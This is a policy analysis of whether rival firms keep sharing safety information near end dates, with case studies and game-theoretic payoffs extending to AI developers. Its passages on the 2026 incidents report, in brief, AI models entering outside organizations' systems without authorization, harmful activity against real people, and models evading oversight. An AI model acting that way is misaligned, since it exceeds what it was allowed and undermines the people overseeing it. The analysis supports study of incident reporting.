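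Andersen gave no figures. He credited his agency's reputation for the continued cooperation, so he had some reason to present it favorably. But he also wanted Congress to renew the act for ten years, and a collapse in sharing would have helped his case.

Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security vendor SecurityScorecard, made the most dramatic claim. In a 2025 CyberScoop opinion article, *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, he wrote that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70 percent. He attributed the figure to "preliminary data" from industry sharing groups and federal partners, but didn't name them, link to the data or say which periods he was comparing.

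SecurityScorecard's *Critical Update* (2026) repeated the figure in January, this time as a fall of about 70 percent in indicators shared "across sectors". It cited no source and did not mention preliminary data or formal channels, so it adds no evidence to the company's first statement.

Even if the figure is right, it may be a poor measure of companies' willingness to share. The main formal channel is the government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, which sends threat data from computer to computer. Most of its indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, so its volume can change greatly for reasons unrelated to companies. That volume fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, while the act was fully in force, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing, according to an inspector general's review reported by The Record.

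The shutdown makes the fall even harder to interpret, because it covered the same six weeks as the first lapse. Agencies sent staff and contractors home, which could have reduced the flow of government indicators even if the law had stayed in force. A fair test would compare what companies alone contributed before, during and after the lapse, but neither Andersen nor Centrella offered one.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. Before the lapse, he warned that uncertainty would reduce sharing. In October 2026, he said he hadn't seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he thought the act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Computer Weekly also judged that the first lapse had little effect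 on sharing in practice.

Daniel's account is probably the best available, since he sees many companies' behavior and reported less damage than he had predicted. His account and Schwartz's remarks suggest that established members shared slightly less or more slowly, and that more sharing may have been lost from companies that never joined.

### Losing the protection but keeping the partner

When legal protection lapses, sharing costs more, but the companies can still reward or punish each other afterwards. Suppose the lapse raises the cost of sharing in the developers' game from 1 to 1.5. If both developers still share, each gets 1.5 a quarter instead of 2. In an exchange with no known end, they can then sustain sharing only if the weight on the next quarter is at least 1/2, up from 1/3.

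The timing of any decline should also differ. If a relationship is about to end, companies have less to lose by withholding information, so sharing should decline before the end date. If only the legal protection is about to end, sharing is as safe as ever until that date, so the decline should come afterwards and reverse when the protection returns. The decline that Schwartz described began after the act expired, and he blamed legal reviews.

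There is little sign that sharing declined before the law expired. BISI's *Expiry of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Law (CISA)* reports that the volume of shared threat information rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, the last full year before the expiry. The totals are too erratic to prove that companies became more willing to share, but if sharing had been unraveling, we would expect the totals to fall.

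Most of the sharing relationships also had some support besides the act. IT-ISAC said its members had shared threat data before 2015 and would continue, though it expected some companies to withdraw. An antitrust policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission still gave some reassurance. The Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025).

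Some companies also treated the lapse as temporary. MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn* reports that the security company Halcyon said it would share information as if the protections still applied, because it expected some sort of renewal. The February law later renewed them.

Short extensions may still deter newcomers, who have to pay for legal advice and technical connections before they get anything back. Suppose that A and B's exchange now runs one quarter at a time and really does end if nobody renews it. A developer that already belongs will keep sharing if the chance of each renewal is at least 1/3. If a newcomer must first spend 5 on joining, it expects to recover that only when

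2/(1 − q) ≥ 5, or q ≥ 3/5.

With a 50 percent chance of renewal, existing members would therefore stay but newcomers would not join, which is the pattern Daniel described. A ten-year extension would help attract newcomers even if it had no effect on current members.

The act satisfied only one of the premises behind unraveling, common knowledge of the end date. Unraveling also assumes that nothing before the date affects what happens afterwards, which was clearly false here because the companies expected to keep dealing with each other and thought Congress might renew the law. The payoffs may not have been those of a prisoner's dilemma, since a company loses little by reporting someone else's attack. The case is therefore good evidence that a sunset clause need not end sharing, but weak evidence about what companies would do if their relationship were ending.

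The act doesn't specifically mention AI, but Daniel thinks its definitions could arguably cover much of the threat data that AI companies need to share. He wants Congress to add distillation attacks, which Anthropic has reported against its model Claude. The act seems much less likely to protect a developer's evidence that its own model is dangerous.

### The race to fix computers before 2000

No legislature could postpone the year 2000 fault. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and fail or produce wrong results. A company could help others by telling them which products had the fault and which repairs worked. But it risked a lawsuit if the information turned out to be wrong or revealed that its own products would fail.

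President Clinton proposed a law to reduce this risk on July 14, 1998, and signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on October 19. Under the act, anyone suing a company over an inaccurate statement about the fault generally had to show that the company knew the statement was wrong, meant to mislead or was reckless about the truth. Plaintiffs usually couldn't use a company's formal readiness disclosure as proof that its contents were true. The act also temporarily exempted companies from antitrust law when they worked together on the problem.

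These protections covered statements made up to July 14, 2001, more than 18 months after the deadline, so companies still had them in the last weeks of 1999.

Official reports suggest sharing increased as the deadline approached. In February 1999, a Senate special committee found that companies still disclosed too little, which it blamed on fear of lawsuits and of losing a competitive advantage. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the national effort, gathered survey results from industry associations and published assessments in January, April, August and November. The electricity industry's reliability council collected progress reports from utilities and organized drills in April and September.

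The exchange was most intense at the end. In June 1999, the government set up an Information Coordination Center, which collected reports from industries, agencies and other countries as the date changed. *The Journey to Y2K* (2000), the council's final report, describes this work. If companies had treated December 1999 like quarter 8 of the developers' game, they would have withheld their reports when the center most needed them.

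These reports don't count individual disclosures, and they rely heavily on companies' accounts of their own progress. Companies also had reasons other than the 1998 act to share information. The Securities and Exchange Commission required public companies to describe their readiness, customers demanded assurances from suppliers, and another law began limiting lawsuits over the fault in July 1999. So the evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence that the act caused it.

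The approaching date probably encouraged sharing because it made information more urgent. A repair that one company found in December could prevent a failure elsewhere, but would be much less useful in January. Companies also depended on each other's computers. A bank with perfect systems could still have trouble if its telephone company or electricity supplier failed, so it had a reason to share a repair even if it got nothing in return.

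The end date was common knowledge, as unraveling requires, but two other conditions for unraveling did not hold. Many companies gained by sharing even in the last round, and withholding information could still hurt suppliers after the date, because they needed their customers in January and might have had to defend their conduct in court.

After the date passed without major failures, the center closed and the industry surveys stopped, though the legal protection continued. In 2025, the legal protection for cyber threat data ended, but the threats continued and companies kept sharing. In both cases, companies' need for the information seems to have mattered more than legal protection.

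### Data about nuclear weapons

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect on February 5, 2011, with a term of ten years. Twice a year, each country gave the other updated data on its missiles, bombers and launchers, including their locations. Each also reported changes as they happened and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases.

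Russia and the United States could monitor this exchange much better than most companies could monitor one of their own. If Russia reported that a missile carried a certain number of warheads, American inspectors could visit the base and check. Each country could also watch the other's launchers by satellite, though satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile.

The exchange broke down in stages:

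- **March 2020:** Both countries paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- **February 2021:** They extended the treaty by five years, two days before it would have expired.
- **August 2022:** Russia refused to let inspections resume, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- **February 2023:** President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped providing the treaty's data and notifications.
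- **March to June 2023:** The United States withheld its own twice-yearly data and then most of its notifications.
- **February 2026:** The treaty expired with no binding replacement.

The American response resembles the plan in which A shares until B withholds. But both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and they continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Unlike sharing data, keeping to a limit didn't have to help a country's rival.

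The loss of information left the State Department unable to determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023. The department told Congress this in January 2024, and said it didn't believe Russia had gone far above the treaty's limits.

The war in Ukraine explains the timing better than the expiry date. When Russia refused inspections, it complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for its inspectors to work in the United States. When Putin suspended the treaty, he cited Western support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bases that housed nuclear bombers. Neither explanation concerned the expiry date, which was still almost three years away.

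Governments' stated reasons may not be their real ones, so the end of the treaty's first term is a useful comparison. In September 2020, the two countries exchanged data as usual, although the treaty had only five months left and they hadn't agreed to extend it. That could have been their last regular exchange. An extension was still possible, so this case doesn't fully test the effect of a known end date, but the approaching date alone evidently didn't stop them from sharing data.

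The expiry date could still have made suspension easier. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two countries used it in 2021. After that, they needed a new agreement to continue the exchange beyond February 2026. By suspending in February 2023, Russia gave up six regular exchanges of data, compared with about thirty if it had suspended in 2011.

The reputation model also allows a breakdown three years early if trust is low enough, so the timing alone doesn't rule out the end date as a cause. This doesn't show that the model explains what happened, because the two governments' payoffs were different from A and B's. The stated reasons and the 2020 exchange are more useful evidence than the timing.

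The expiry date was common knowledge throughout, and after 2021 it was a firmer end than either of the dates American companies faced. But two other premises of backward induction failed. The countries would remain nuclear rivals after 2026 and might need a new agreement, so their conduct could affect what came later. They also could not foresee the payoffs of every remaining round. The war changed those payoffs during the treaty by making Russia less willing to help the United States and giving it a reason to use the exchange as leverage, and in 2011 neither country could have known what sharing would be worth in 2023.

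## What AI developers share and what others can check

The cyber threat law, the year 2000 effort and New START all had public end dates. Most exchanges between AI developers have no stated end date, so researchers can't check whether sharing drops as the end approaches. Exchanges also vary a great deal in whether anyone would notice a developer withholding a finding, which is easier to examine.

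### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary March 2025 agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people who try to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Internal incidents don't fit neatly into these categories. If a model enters another company's systems during a badly configured test, it may have shown a dangerous capability under the third category, which includes autonomy and offensive hacking. But the main lesson for other developers is how to set up a test. A member could keep such an incident to itself and reasonably say that the agreement didn't cover it.

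*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that this had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of findings or names the members that contributed them, so an outsider can't tell whether all six companies share regularly or one of them supplies nearly everything.

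Members can see what the others share but not what they withhold. Publishing a count of each member's contributions would be of limited help, because a member could pad its count with trivial findings.

The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with a finding. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards and planning for incidents. This should reassure a developer that fears, as in Ding's model, that its warning will speed up a rival. But the developer would have trouble catching a rival that broke the rule, because the evidence would be inside the rival's research program.

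The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build advanced models. Each finding could then protect more companies, which strengthens the case for sharing even in a last round. But more rivals would also learn of each finding, and larger groups cooperated less in laboratory experiments.

In its May brief, the Forum recommended voluntary sharing for near misses and other events too minor for a formal report to the government. This may encourage companies to be candid, but withholding is hardest to notice when sharing is voluntary. Formal reports may not help rivals either, unless the government passes on what it learns.

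### One round of testing each other

The joint evaluation of 2025 was much easier to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published their results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested models including o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that the safeguards wouldn't interfere with the tests.

Some results were unflattering. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for false statements and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's tests had shown room for improvement in OpenAI's models, for instance in how readily they helped with misuse.

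A single exchange with no scheduled repeat resembles quarter 8 of the developers' game, in which neither A nor B would share. OpenAI and Anthropic took part anyway, probably because their payoffs differed from those in the table. A company loses little by publishing flaws in a competitor's product. The tested models were already public, so others could have found many of the same flaws, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. Both companies could also improve their tests. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests covered situations outside its own research priorities, such as whistleblowing, and Anthropic hoped the exercise would help establish best practices, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

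The exercise is therefore good evidence that rivals will cooperate a single time if they have little to lose and everyone can see the results. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would share flaws in unreleased models.

OpenAI wrote that more standardized tools would make future rounds easier, but it didn't give a date for one. The closest thing to a successor went through a third party, METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. This arrangement lets rivals all read the same report without having to open their records to each other.

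### How the 2026 incidents came out

The summer of 2026 offers some evidence about internal incidents, which rivals are usually least able to discover. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered outside systems came about ten days after OpenAI's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and Meta followed within a week.

All three companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but Anthropic described its search as a response to OpenAI's public disclosure. The members may also have exchanged details privately. But if the first company to find a problem had immediately warned the others through the Forum, Anthropic might have started its search sooner.

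Most of the news came from the developers themselves, but some came from government testers. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organizations (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

Some incidents took a long time to emerge. Anthropic overlooked its fourth case in its own records for more than six months, so a rival would have been very unlikely to spot it from outside.

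A delay of that length would do only moderate damage to an exchange if every act of withholding eventually came to light. Suppose discovery takes two quarters. B could then withhold in quarters 6, 7 and 8 before A learned of the first breach. B would gain 3 and lose its chance of another term, so sharing requires

qV ≥ 3, or 16q ≥ 3(1 − q), or q ≥ 3/19.

If a breach takes two quarters to discover, the required chance of renewal rises from 6 percent to about 16 percent. If only one breach in fifty were ever discovered, it would be 76 percent even with no delay. Whether a breach is discovered at all therefore matters more here than whether discovery takes two quarters.

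The summer's disclosures probably make companies look more open than they are about other incidents. Outsiders don't see an incident that stays within a developer's own network, but in each of these cases a model had reached somebody else's systems. Once Anthropic had warned the affected organizations, people outside the company knew what had happened, and it would have been hard to keep it from rivals.

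OpenAI has begun to disclose a wider range of problems. On September 16, it introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing unintended model behavior, such as evading oversight. It published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior at the same time, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Rivals can learn from these reports but can't tell what OpenAI left out.

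### Three proposals for sharing incidents

After the July disclosures, companies and governments proposed more regular ways to share this kind of information. Reports of the three main plans mention no end date.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, researchers and others | Collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses | Draft open for comment in September 2026 |
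| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with other members undecided | Set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Singapore's pilot | Interested countries and other parties | Exchange information on serious incidents and emerging risks | Proposed on October 28, 2026 |

The most detailed proposal is SAFE, from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. Companies including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face led the drafting. Members would have to report any case in which an AI system entered an outside system without authorization, even if the operator had believed the AI was in a simulation. That rule would have covered Anthropic's incidents.

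Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and, when appropriate, publish a preliminary account within 30 days. Members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Deadlines make withholding easier to prove. At present, a developer that takes three months to disclose an incident can say it was still investigating. Under SAFE, a member that had known about the incident for those three months would be in breach.

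Members would also preserve evidence, including the instructions an AI system received and the tools it used. An Nvidia executive compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The records could later help investigators establish what a developer knew and when, but only if something prompted an investigation.

Muncaster quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes the case of an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails. For the same reason, a member could leave near misses out of its reports with little fear of discovery. SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that report, although an Nvidia security official told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

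SAFE's largest gap is its membership. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when the alliance published the draft on August 4, although Amazon and Microsoft were contributing software. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the plan as a starting point for discussion. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the plan as a request for comments.

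Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own AI standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, first proposed a body like the one through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

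The authority could help with detection by setting rules for reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors who could check whether companies followed them. But Stan notes that the founders haven't set out its enforcement powers. Membership is also undecided, and Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be among the first companies it assessed, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

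Competition law may be less of an obstacle than the Frontier Model Forum feared. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, Claims Journal reported. Two senators nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Other companies' lawyers may be more cautious than OpenAI's, so the exemption could still help more companies share information.

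Singapore's proposal would draw on people outside the developers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most knowledge about the safety of these models comes from the companies that build them, but that the businesses and governments that use them also see serious failures and near misses. He suggested that interested countries agree on categories of incident and test ways to exchange reports securely. If several users reported the same fault in B's model, A would have reason to suspect that B had known of it. But users can't report on models that B hasn't released or on B's internal tests.

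All three plans depend on agreement about what counts as an incident. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Without one, a developer can honestly believe that an event doesn't need to be reported and say nothing about it. If the three bodies adopted different definitions, a developer could still choose the one that required the least disclosure.

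### Assessors inside Anthropic

An outside assessor working inside a company can look for findings the company hasn't disclosed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators whose role would include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace.

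*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR decides what to publish and that Anthropic can't veto its reports. Anthropic can require redactions, however, and it soon did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

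The same fear of losing lead time discourages developers from sharing findings directly. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly where information was missing.

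A report about safety incidents may be less heavily redacted than the November assessment, which concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That is among the most valuable things a rival could learn. In an earlier case, METR saw five passages of an Anthropic risk report that the public version left out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In both cases, METR knew more than the public did and could say whether the missing material changed its opinion.

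According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so other developers may make similar arrangements. Anthropic uses two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several others in October.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company's staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

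These objections are weaker against an assessor than against a regulator, because an assessor doesn't need authority over a company to tell others what it has seen. But METR needs continued access, and it might lose that access if it accused Anthropic of withholding a finding. Similarly, A would hurt itself by complaining about B before the regulatory review. Ending the arrangement would also hurt Anthropic, since rivals would notice and might suspect the reason.

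### From private hints to a common signal

A public METR report reaches every developer at once, and each knows the others can read it, so it could serve as a common signal even if it contained mistakes.

This signal can survive redactions, because A can decide whether to keep sharing if it knows that B withheld a finding, even if it doesn't know what the finding was. Suppose an assessor inside B notices half of the findings that B withholds. If the assessor can always publish the fact that B withheld something, the chance of detection is 0.5, and sharing can last only if the chance of renewal is at least 11 percent. If B can remove nine out of ten of these statements, the chance of detection falls to 0.05 and the required chance of renewal rises to 56 percent. The assessor's right to mention a redaction is therefore worth protecting, even when the details have to stay secret.

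The assessors' reports only partly meet this need. They mainly cover whether a company's models and practices are dangerous, so a company could get a good assessment while sharing nothing with its rivals. To detect withholding, METR would have to compare what Anthropic knows with what it has sent to the Frontier Model Forum, and the announced arrangement doesn't clearly include that task. Amodei said evaluators should verify companies' "safety practices and commitments", which could include the Forum's agreement. But the agreement is voluntary, so METR would first need to know which findings a member was expected to share.

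## Regulatory reviews and model releases as end dates

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement may have no stated end, but its members regularly face other important dates, such as when a regulator gains new powers or a company launches a model. The same companies are usually still competing afterward. How such a date affects sharing depends on what ends, what follows, whether the event recurs and whether anyone later discovers what a developer withheld.

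### A promise that lasts until the law arrives

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the second commitment, the companies promised to work toward sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and agreed to set up or join a forum to do so.

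In the text OpenAI published, the companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which is an end point without a date. It's debatable whether that has happened. California and the European Union now regulate some of the same issues, but their rules require developers to report to governments, not competitors, so the second commitment arguably has no replacement yet. Backward induction works only if both developers can identify the last quarter, and this wording doesn't let them.

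Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. They scored 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the commitments, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information, so membership probably raised their scores a little, but not enough to explain their whole lead over the other companies.

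These scores are weak evidence about private sharing, because a company could have exchanged findings without publishing them. A more important criticism from Wang and colleagues is that nobody created a way to monitor the commitments. A company could have ignored the second commitment from the start, even with no known end date, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it.

In March 2025, the commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). The version of the page Anthropic (2025) published that August lists them again. People noticed the change because the page was public, but they would have had no clue like this if a company had quietly stopped sharing findings.

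### Europe's year between duties and fines

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. A recent amendment postponed the act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that it didn't change this enforcement date.

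During the year in between, developers of the most advanced models had to assess and reduce serious risks, but the Commission couldn't fine them. Its AI Office instead held technical discussions with them, which it still treats as its first resort, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026, the office can also demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

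So only the year without fines ended on August 2, 2026. The companies, their duties and their discussions with the AI Office all continued, and it became easier to expose companies that had withheld information earlier. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, and another for businesses that build on their models. An employee who knew a company had hidden an incident in the spring could report it in the autumn. If the company still hadn't told the authorities by then, it would presumably still be in breach.

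The disclosures of summer 2026 offer a rough test of whether companies stop sharing safety information as enforcement approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in the last two weeks before the enforcement powers took effect, and Meta followed a few days afterwards. The approaching date evidently didn't stop them from disclosing, although these incidents would have been hard to hide anyway.

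### Reports that go to governments

One way developers can comply with the AI Act is to follow a voluntary code of practice, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Signatories agree to report serious incidents on a schedule that the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made incident reporting a legal duty in that state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

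| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| First report of an incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Later reports | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional | Optional |

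Rivals may learn little from any of these reports. California can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but its public records law exempts them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's reports are exempt too. From 2028, a state office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly summary with the developers' names removed. Even if rivals saw this summary, they might have to wait a year for it and find it too general to use.

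Both states also define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers:

- Death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or after the developer loses control of the model.
- Harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

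Under this definition, Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report that its models had entered three organizations' systems, since nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale. The definition also excludes most near misses, jailbreaks and attacks by outsiders. So the state laws let developers decide whether to share many of the findings that rivals could use.

A legal duty could still discourage such sharing. A company might decide that reporting to the government was enough, or its lawyers might worry that a message to a rival would later prove that the company had known about an incident and failed to report it. But a duty can also make sharing easier, because telling B adds less legal risk once A has told a regulator about the incident. The Commission has tried to reassure companies by saying that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident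 reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The state laws also make it harder for developers to hide that they have withheld safety information. Developers must describe, as far as they safely can, what they remove from published safety documents, and must keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations.

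These duties seem more likely to support voluntary sharing than to replace it. California's lawmakers justified their law partly by pointing out that some developers weren't voluntarily reporting enough. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a framework for complying with that law and a separate voluntary safety policy that could go further. It also still listed its Frontier Model Forum membership among its ways of sharing information. This is one company's account of itself, but it gives no sign that the law had led Anthropic to stop sharing voluntarily.

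### Two reasons to go quiet before a review

Suppose developers share less in the last two quarters before a regulatory review. The cause could be unraveling, if they expect their dealings to end with the review. They could also be sharing less because disclosure has become riskier. If A finds that its model can help a novice attack a power grid, officials who learn of this might write stricter rules. A might then not tell even B, because B could pass the finding on to the officials.

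To separate the two effects, let c be the cost of sharing a finding, while the other developer still gains 3. If both share, each gets 3 − c a quarter. In an exchange with no known end, where w is the weight on the next quarter, sharing is at least as good as withholding when

(3 − c)/(1 − w) ≥ 3, or w ≥ c/3.

| Cost of sharing (c) | Payoff to each developer if both share | Weight needed on the next quarter |
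|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | −1 | No weight is enough |

The loss from sharing might fall to 0.6 if a developer had already reported the finding to a regulator. If it rises to 4, each developer has a net loss of 1 a quarter when both share, and breaks even when neither does. Both would rather stop, so sharing ends even if they trust each other, can detect every breach and expect to deal with each other forever.

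This result depends on having only two developers. In a group of six, each finding could help five others. If a developer still lost only 4 by sharing with all of them, each would get 15 − 4, or 11, in a quarter when everyone shared. However, the finding could reach the regulator through any recipient, so the loss might grow with the size of the group. The table also leaves out any harm to the public that a finding could prevent.

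Now suppose that the cost is 4 only in quarters 7 and 8, just before the review, and 1 in every other quarter. A and B do best if they stop sharing for those two quarters and resume in quarter 9. Someone who saw only the first eight quarters could easily mistake this pause for unraveling.

If A and B foresee the pause, it also weakens their incentives in quarter 6. A developer that withholds then gains 1 immediately, while the payoffs of 2 that it puts at risk don't begin until quarter 9. Sharing in quarter 6 requires

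2w³/(1 − w) ≥ 1,

so w has to be at least 0.59 instead of 1/3. A patient developer would still share, but an impatient one might stop before the cost had even risen.

Whether sharing recovers after the review would help distinguish the two causes. It should recover if developers held back because they had more to lose from disclosure before the review, but not if the relationship has ended. The types of finding they withhold would also help. An approaching review gives developers more to lose by revealing their own incidents and their models' dangerous capabilities, but it shouldn't make them much less willing to share information about attackers. Unraveling would affect every type of finding that has the payoffs in the original table.

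A longer agreement can prevent unraveling, but it doesn't help when sharing lowers a developer's payoff by 4. In that case, limits on how regulators may use shared findings, like those in the cyber threat law, could reduce the loss.

Regulators can also discourage silence by penalizing developers whose undisclosed findings come out later. Suppose A would lose 4 by disclosing a finding before the review. If it stays silent and the finding comes out later, it loses the same 4 plus a penalty. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty has to be at least 16 to make disclosure worthwhile. With an even chance, a penalty of 4 is enough. Whistleblower channels and record-keeping rules make discovery more likely, so they can encourage disclosure before a review even though they mostly uncover findings afterwards.

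### The weeks before a launch

Developers have the strongest reason to withhold safety information just before a launch. Customers are comparing products, and a rival that learns of a weakness could point it out to them or launch its own model sooner. It could also copy a new safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had investors to consider. Axios reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

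Much of this pressure eases after the launch, so a developer may prefer to delay sharing a finding rather than bury it. Suppose A loses 2 by sharing six weeks before a launch but only 0.5 by sharing afterwards, when rivals can test the model for themselves. Suppose the delay also lowers the finding's value to B from 3 to 2.5. Together, the two developers gain 1 if A shares at once and 2 if it waits. If they take turns launching models, both might therefore accept each other's delays. But an accident that the finding would have prevented could happen during those six weeks.

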